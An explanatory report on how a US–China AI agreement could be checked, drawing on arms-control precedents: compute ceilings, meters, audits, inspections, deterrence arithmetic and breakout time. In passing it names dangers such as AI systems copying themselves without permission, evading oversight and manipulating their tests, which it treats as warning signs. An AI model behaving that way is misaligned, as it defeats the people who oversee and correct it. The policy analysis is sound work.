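# Mutual audits, inspections and an international body for US–China cooperation on AI risk

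## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what checking an agreement means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mostly American and Chinese. The US and Chinese governments have talked on and off since 2024 about the risks of these systems, and in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They have not agreed on any way to check what the other is doing. If China's government promised that no Chinese company would train a model above a certain size, the US government would have only its own satellites and intelligence services to check whether that was true. China's government would be no better placed to check an American promise.

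Proposals for filling this gap follow three models. Mutual audits would let outside examiners study each country's AI models and the companies that make them. Inspections would send people into data centers. An international body would set common rules and judge who was following them, which is roughly what people mean by an "AI WTO", after the World Trade Organization. All three need an agreement specific enough to check, and the two governments have so far agreed on very little that is.

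### The diplomatic record, 2024 to 2026

Official talks began in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and achieved little. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a "mismatch" between the technical experts the Americans brought and the diplomats the Chinese brought. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to different expectations, with the US side wanting a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks and the Chinese side wanting an end to US export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China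 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials saw the talks as one way to support the wider relationship, much as they had seen earlier climate dialogues. Accounts also differ on the topic of the talks, as Brookings describes the meeting as one about military AI.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing ahead of the new dialogue, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It was a declaration of intent, and neither government offered the other a way to check that its nuclear command worked as declared. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the US administration changed. More than two years passed without an official AI dialogue, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*,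 called remarkable given how fast the technology was advancing.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the idea. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The American side made the more specific proposal. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty, and that the US trade representative ruled out any discussion of export controls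 on AI chips. China's commerce ministry later called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade negotiators had taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats handled in 2024.

The United States and China agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US readout is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general,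 so the title does not limit the dialogue to systems that surpass humans.

The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes the same dialogue, with a round in November, and the same channel. The governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), but it continued to say "artificial intelligence". The difference is small, but it shows that separate summaries let each government describe the same agreement in its own way. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

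The incident channel is the most practical item on this list, and also the least defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not name who would staff the channel or describe what would follow an alert. Bessent had spoken in September of moving from opacity to "more transparency", and a working channel would give some, but only about incidents that a government chose to report. If a company in one country lost control of a model and its government kept quiet, the other government could not tell from the channel that anything had happened.

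Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that China was ready to continue the dialogue with the United States, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI worldwide. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

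Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The news about AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has him applying the promise to "any military decisions" in one sentence and only to a "major military operation" in another. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the first version of the promise but perhaps not the second. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said in October that AI should stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for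 China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), but he was talking about AI development in general. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still listed the talks as forthcoming. IANS had taken the "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent's statement that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue fits that reading. Brookings' announcement of a 23 November discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not settle the matter. By 5 December neither government appears to have announced a separate session, released any testing practices the two had exchanged, or said that the incident channel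 was operating. If the summit was the round, its only known result on AI is the understanding about military decisions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Models, weights and compute

An agreement can be checked only if it refers to things that exist in the world, and in AI there are only a few candidates.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Singer's examples in May 2026 were Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades. A model that is at the frontier now may be ordinary within a year.

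AI models differ mostly in their *weights*, the numbers learned in training. A large model may have two trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and copying the weights leaves the original unchanged.

A *training run* is the computation that produces or improves a model's weights. In its main stage, a cluster of chips feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks and reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

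Both activities consume *compute*, meaning chips and the calculation they do. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights in use at each step, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model that uses two trillion weights and learns from 80 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁷ FLOP, a one followed by 27 zeros.

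The H200, made by the US company Nvidia, was the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper, but perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in a real training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep about 290,000 chips busy for 100 days. A run of this size needs an *AI data center*, a building or campus with tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips, fast links that let them work on one model together, and enough cooling and electricity to run them, in this case several hundred megawatts. The same chips can do training one week and inference the next.

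### Verification, monitoring, audit and inspection

These four words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Suppose, for example, that both governments promise that no company on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. (The limit is on compute because a limit on the number of weights would miss a smaller model trained for much longer.) Let a Chinese company be the *prover*, the party whose activity is checked, and the US government the *verifier*, the party that checks it. The Chinese government would also check US companies in the same way.

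*Monitoring* is the continuous collection of data about an activity, by instruments on site or from a distance. Here the instrument could be a sealed electricity meter, or a network tap, which copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. Suppose the company declares a data center with 100,000 chips of the H200 class, and the meter runs for 100 days. Even if every chip had worked on a single model throughout, at the rate given above, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a third of the ceiling. This rules out a breach at that site during that period, without anyone having to look at a model. With 400,000 chips, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the ceiling. The meter alone could not show whether a breach had occurred, because the chips may have spent those days answering customers' questions.

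An *audit* helps here. It is a structured examination of a company's models, records and procedures against a stated standard. Auditors at the larger site would ask for the training logs, the schedule of which chips did which job, and copies of the weights saved at different stages, then add up the compute behind each model. They might find three models, each under the ceiling, or they might find that two projects with different names were one long run, with the second starting from the first's final weights. But an audit relies on what the company hands over, so a company that kept false records could pass.

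An *on-site inspection* is a visit to a facility, under agreed rules, by staff of the other party or of an international body. Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, check the seals on the meter and search for cables that bypass the tap. They would catch a company that declared 100,000 chips but installed 400,000. They would learn much less about whether the company stayed under the ceiling, because looking at a chip doesn't show what it computed last month.

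*Verification* is the whole process by which the US government would determine how confident it can be that China is keeping the agreement. It includes all of the above, plus what the verifier can learn on its own through national technical means (its satellites, sensors and intelligence). Those matter because meters, auditors and inspectors cover only the sites specified under the agreement, which would not include an undeclared data center. Verification also requires judgment. Suppose that the meter fails for nine days, or that the logs for one model add up to 1.02 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two percent over the limit. Somebody has to decide whether that is cheating, a rounding dispute or a broken instrument, and the agreement has to settle in advance who decides.

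A verifier can test compliance with a compute ceiling against a number, but the Shenzhen understanding on military AI sets no number to test. Checking it would mean finding out whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved what a machine recommended. No instrument can measure that, and the records that might show it are among the last that either military would open to the other.

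## Why rivals would need to check each other, and when checking is enough

Meters, auditors and inspectors cost money and expose secrets, so a government needs a reason to want them. The usual argument is that some AI risks would hurt both the United States and China, but a country that holds back its own AI development to reduce those risks loses ground to the other. Each government will therefore hold back only if it is fairly confident that the other is doing the same. Since neither trusts the other's word, that confidence has to come from checking.

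*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), published eight days before Xi arrived in Washington, makes this argument clearly. Shlomit Wagman has experience of governments that cheat, having chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Critics dispute every step of the argument, and some of them are at least partly right.

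### Objections to the argument

Wagman lists only a few shared dangers: AI systems that copy themselves without permission, speed up the building of their own successors, evade oversight, or help someone cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. Werbach, in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that many other dangerous uses of frontier AI have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack. That removes some of the common ground on cyberattacks, because a government may want the same capability it fears others having. Both governments still share an interest in preventing loss of control, because a system that ignores orders has no military use.

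In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) doubts that two governments can contain AI risk. Nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and sit in known places, while AI models spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. This spread is a good reason to doubt that a bilateral agreement would stop the misuse of models that anyone can already download. It is a weaker objection to an agreement on new frontier training runs, which still need a very large data center.

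It is disputed whether restraint would put a country at much of a disadvantage. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call the "AI race" a misnomer. Goldstein and Salib, in Lawfare, also think racing is misguided, but they explain that governments fear coming second because it could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered military dominance. The argument that rivals need to check each other holds if governments believe this, and Trump's reluctance in September to accept guardrails suggests that he does.

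*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises a narrower objection, that safety concerns affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This is plausible for testing requirements but much less plausible for a halt. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a rival six months behind would catch up with a halted leader in about a year.

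A year is still a fair amount of time, and some people conclude that the United States could use it without asking China for anything. *America First*, an essay on Substack, raises this possibility, arguing that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* holds that the US government could require American companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. Gan's numbers partly support this view. In his scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, and if both pause, it falls to 27 percent. The rival's restraint therefore adds almost nothing in the first year, but it matters a great deal afterward, because a leader that stays paused alone loses its lead,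 while a joint pause could run to 24 months and lower the chance to 7 percent.

The comparison is more useful than the percentages, which assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs. If the other program instead runs to completion, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. In any case, the country that is behind doesn't have a year to spare, because it falls further behind from the day it stops.

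Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, goes further and argues that much useful cooperation needs no verification. In what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would test its models and build safeguards for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would exchange methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, preferring techniques that add far more safety than capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving to an adversary. Officials can't take each other's assurances at face value, but Sheehan thinks that in a long technical conversation they can tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Brookings cites the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because neither government's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's.

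Sheehan is right about measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does. If an American company finds that its model can design a pathogen and fixes the problem, Americans are safer even if no Chinese company does the same, so it would be foolish to wait for an inspection regime. But stopping a training run is different if a rival would then complete it. A government would want to stop only if the other side did too, and talks between experts can't show whether it has. Sheehan accepts that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. The case for verification rests on the measures his approach leaves out. Whether the current talks should aim for those measures is a separate dispute.

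Some also doubt that checking leads to confidence. An essay published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that trust is essential because AI systems act fast and fail in ambiguous ways: "What is, in fact, a failure may be perceived as intent." Good records would help establish whether an AI agent that attacked a foreign network had escaped or followed orders. But false alarms from a monitoring system would add to the suspicion, so checking can replace trust only if both sides believe the monitoring results.

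*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security mechanisms built into AI chips, argues that verification makes leaving an agreement less tempting. Some critics expect any such agreement to collapse because that temptation is too great. With verification, either side can still leave suddenly, but the other side sees it and can leave at once too, so the defector has little time to build a lead. The argument holds only while nobody has compromised the verification.

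### When cheating does not pay

A little arithmetic shows how good the checking has to be. Take compliance as the baseline. Let G be what a government gains by cheating if nobody finds out in time, L what it loses if the other side does find out, and p the chance of timely detection. Cheating brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so it doesn't pay when

pL ≥ (1 − p)G, or equivalently p ≥ G / (G + L).

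With G = 10 and L = 5, p must be at least 10/15, or two thirds. At exactly that level the expected loss (2/3 × 5) equals the expected gain (1/3 × 10). If G stays at 10, the required chance of detection falls quickly as the loss grows:

| Loss if caught (L) | Chance of timely detection needed (p) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 20% |

A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker instruments. With L = 20, the verifier could miss two out of three violations and cheating would still bring no expected gain.

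But L is hard to raise. Most of it is the loss of the agreement itself, as the other side resumes the race, and a government that expects the agreement to collapse anyway has less to lose. That expectation would be understandable. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario for a US–China deal, and one of its co-authors, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or badly degrading in its first ten years. G can also be very large. If a government thinks a secret lead in AI would bring lasting military dominance, G might be 100 instead of 10. With L = 5, the verifier would then need a 95 percent chance of catching a violation.

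Some people think the chance of detection would be high. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. Even so, the condition describes only a government that calculates gains and losses this way. A verifier that regards one successful violation as a catastrophe would want p much higher than deterrence requires.

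### Breakout time

Detection is timely only if the other side can still respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The time from the start of cheating to that advantage is called *breakout time*. If inspectors need four months to find a secret program and the other government needs three more to restart its own, detection and response take seven months in total. That is fast enough if breakout takes a year, but too slow if it takes six months.

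The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, applies the idea to a pause in AI development. Here, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The essay proposes that negotiators choose which models and how many chips to permit so that this time is long enough. The two limits can substitute for each other, so a pause that allowed a more capable model but half as many chips might leave the same breakout time.

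AI is harder to handle this way than uranium. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the other half, but a strong AI model speeds up work on its successor, so progress gets faster toward the end. Because this makes breakout time hard to estimate, the essay proposes a target of two to three years in the hope of getting at least one in practice. The author believes AI able to improve itself without human help is only one or two years away at the current pace. A breakout time of two to three years would therefore require undoing some existing progress, and the author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos and Fable 5.1, which no government has shown any interest in doing.

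### Why a pause becomes harder to verify

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that breakout time shrinks during a pause even if everyone complies. His model has two generic countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

The follower improves through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, which account for 81 percent of its progress at the start. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

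Now suppose both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep installing chips, so total compute doubles every six months. The gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so a secret program that starts two years into the pause does its own research four times as fast as one that starts on the first day. It has the same distance to cover but needs 5.7 months instead of 12.

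The rest of the model elaborates the deterrence condition. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, so the chance of catching a cheat in time must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Monitoring produces findings at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). As w shrinks, m has to rise to keep that chance at 32 percent.

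Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the cost Gan assumes, each will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (open race = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
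| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating is still possible but costs more than the agreement is worth. This date depends heavily on the inputs. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start. Halving it keeps the agreement going until month 31.8 of a planned 36, by which time too little of the pause remains for a secret program to catch up.

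Gan wrote the paper partly to test the five-year pause in Plan A. He finds that the pause can last if cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments delay the agreement's breakdown enough. In the baseline example, the agreement holds for only 18.9 months, less than a third of five years. Planning for a longer pause makes little difference. When Gan tries 72 months, with slower AI progress, the agreement holds until month 19.1. Extrapolating his catch-up equation suggests that a secret program started near the end of a 60-month pause would need little more than a month to catch up. Monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what he assumes for the agreement to hold until then.

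How seriously to take this depends on a few assumptions, most importantly that compute keeps growing. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If an agreement froze the number of chips as well as the models, that point would come later or not at all. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* nevertheless recommends building more chips during a slowdown, so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. It acknowledges that the extra compute is "dry tinder" if the deal fails, and that verifiers must account for a larger share of the chips as the stock grows. To rule out a secret cluster of 100,000 chips, they must account for 99 percent of a stock of ten million, but 99.9 percent of a stock of a hundred million.

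Gan also assumes that the follower relies heavily on the leader's ideas. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement between the two could begin. Another assumption, that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, has the opposite effect. In the example, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, so the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating if all that mattered was who reached that level first.

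Gan also chose the values assigned to each outcome, and the results depend on them. In one variation, he uses the scenario's own 80 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, and the leader would rather stay paused than answer a secret advance by racing. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement then holds for only about four months.

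The model leaves out false alarms and the risk that monitoring exposes military secrets. The trend it predicts is more reliable than its dates, because a government that cheats later needs less time if chips accumulate while AI models do not advance. Deterrence at the lowest sufficient level also offers little protection, since a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

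### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what to do when they appear, rather than start with a pause. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, a sharp move toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, or an unusual jump in compute use. If these signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow down or stop. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit. The Center for American Progress similarly wants the governments to define together what kind of threat from frontier AI would oblige them to slow down.

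Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly", which is the deterrence condition in words. Some cheating would be easier to detect than others. A jump in compute shows up in electricity use, but the share of research done by AI and most attempts to manipulate tests appear only in a company's internal records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, where they could see both. Wagman notes that this solves the problem within a company, but Beijing still wouldn't know what an American lab is doing.

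*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, May 2026) proposes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for penalizing cheating. Private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, much as private banks move money, whereas nuclear weapons were state programs with identifiable facilities. Under the FATF system, experts review how well countries meet common standards, and countries that fail face consequences. In an AI version, panels from government and industry would judge the results, and those who complied would get market access while those who didn't would face rising costs. Wagman considers a US–China understanding essential but not sufficient, and wants a coalition such as the G20 behind it.

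A coalition would raise L, which helps most where detection is weak. But it would have the least leverage over the United States and China, because many of its members depend on American or Chinese technology and would be hurt by any punishment themselves. Penalties could also come too late. Regulators can punish a bank years after it laundered money, but a penalty for a secret AI program is of little use once the program has given its owner a decisive lead. The warning signs would therefore have to appear early. If they appear when a dangerous capability is six months away, the two governments have six months to notice them, argue about what they mean and get companies to stop.

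## What arms control inspections achieved and where they failed

Governments that distrust each other have inspected missiles, uranium and chemical plants for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union did so while each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. Their inspectors and international inspectors were good at confirming that declared objects were where their owners said, but much worse at finding undeclared ones. Some inspectors lost access when relations worsened.

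### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the Acronym Institute, while inspectors from the other side watched. Verifying that neither country built new ones was harder. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars.

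The negotiators decided to have inspectors watch the gate. Up to 30 Americans could live beside the plant, patrol its fence and check what came out, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could not go inside, so Soviet production methods stayed secret. Any railcar big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 had to stop for weighing and measuring, and the Americans could X-ray it with a machine called CargoScan. The image had to be good enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25, whose second stage was only 20 centimeters longer. Eight times a year the Americans could also pick a missile and have its canister opened.

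In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. They checked everything that left the site, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. For most of the first two years, they worked with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. Opening a private company's plant to Soviet officers was new, and American escorts always accompanied them. The US general in charge said the escorts were there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

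CargoScan, the machine for X-raying railcars as they left the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, took 22 months to come into use. In March 1990, Soviet officials who had not yet accepted its operating procedures let three railcars carrying missiles leave unscanned, although the Americans did get one canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning railcars. The treaty had also set up a joint commission for such disputes, and it met 23 times in 13 years.

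By the time INF Treaty inspections ended in May 2001, the United States had carried out 851 at 133 sites, and the Soviet Union and its successor states had carried out 540 at 31 sites. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019. According to the United States, Russia began testing that missile several years after the inspections ended.

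### Counting warheads under START and New START

START, which took effect in 1994, limited long-range nuclear weapons. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, so counting missiles gave a warhead total. This method was simple but inaccurate. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under these rules when it actually had fewer than 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

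New START, in force from 2011, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and let inspectors count warheads in person. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the procedure. Each side gave the other a list showing how many warheads sat on each missile. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice and chose one missile for their hosts to open. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors could still count them. Each side could make ten such visits a year, plus eight to sites that held only missiles and launchers not in service.

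Inspecting ten missiles a year was enough because only large-scale cheating mattered. If Russia had secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in ten, ten random inspections would have found at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If it had done this to one missile in a hundred, the chance would have dropped to about 10 percent, but with at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers, that would have meant at most seven extra warheads, too few to change the nuclear balance.

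Inspectors could also compare what they saw with the full data that the two governments exchanged twice a year and the 43 types of notification they sent each other in between. Every missile had its own identifying mark, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new one left Votkinsk so that American satellites could follow it. But the system did not cover warheads in storage, and it counted a bomber able to carry 16 to 20 weapons as carrying only one.

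Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in 2022, then suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. It also stopped sharing data, and the United States did the same in response. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* reports that, as a result, the State Department could not confirm for three years in a row that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, though American intelligence saw no large breach. For 2024, the department reported that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this finding came from national technical means, which shows that they can be quite capable, but the finding's uncertainty would matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to respond.

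The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year, without verification, and Wolf (2026) reported a few days after the expiry that it would still do so if the United States did. Donald Trump instead wanted a new and better treaty, preferably one that included China, but none exists. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If the United States and Russia loaded every missile and bomber to its maximum, both arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation of American Scientists considers that very unlikely.

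New START's inspection methods worked until an unrelated dispute ended them. An agreement on AI would face the same risk. In 2024 China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over two unrelated issues, arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

### Nuclear bookkeeping and what Iraq hid from it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. Its inspectors are international civil servants, and what they count is mostly kilograms of uranium and plutonium. For each plant and period, they calculate

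unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If nobody has taken anything, the result should be zero, apart from measurement errors, which matter in a large plant. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody had cheated. The agency therefore adds cameras and seals and checks such plants more often. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Routine inspectors go only to agreed points within declared plants, which protects the operators' commercial secrets.

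It also left room for Iraq to cheat. In the 1980s, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The accounts balanced because they had never included the secret material. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to accept far more intrusive inspections, but it still concealed parts of the program. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that these parts came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

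The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium, which may remain even after a room has been scrubbed. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, after having done so under the 2015 nuclear deal.

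### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced a worldwide ban since 1997 with about 100 inspectors. They confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, ending with the last American munitions in 2023.

Commercial chemical plants are harder to judge, because many ordinary chemicals are one or two steps from a weapon. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks, dyes and mustard gas. Companies report production above set quantities, and in a normal year inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites out of several thousand. They give two to five days' notice, compare the equipment and records with the company's declaration, and look for signs of banned agents. When they analyze a sample, they can set the instrument to identify only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so the company's other compounds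 stay secret.

For suspicions that routine visits cannot settle, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which on paper are about as strong as inspection rights get. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The accused country may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team arrives, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote.

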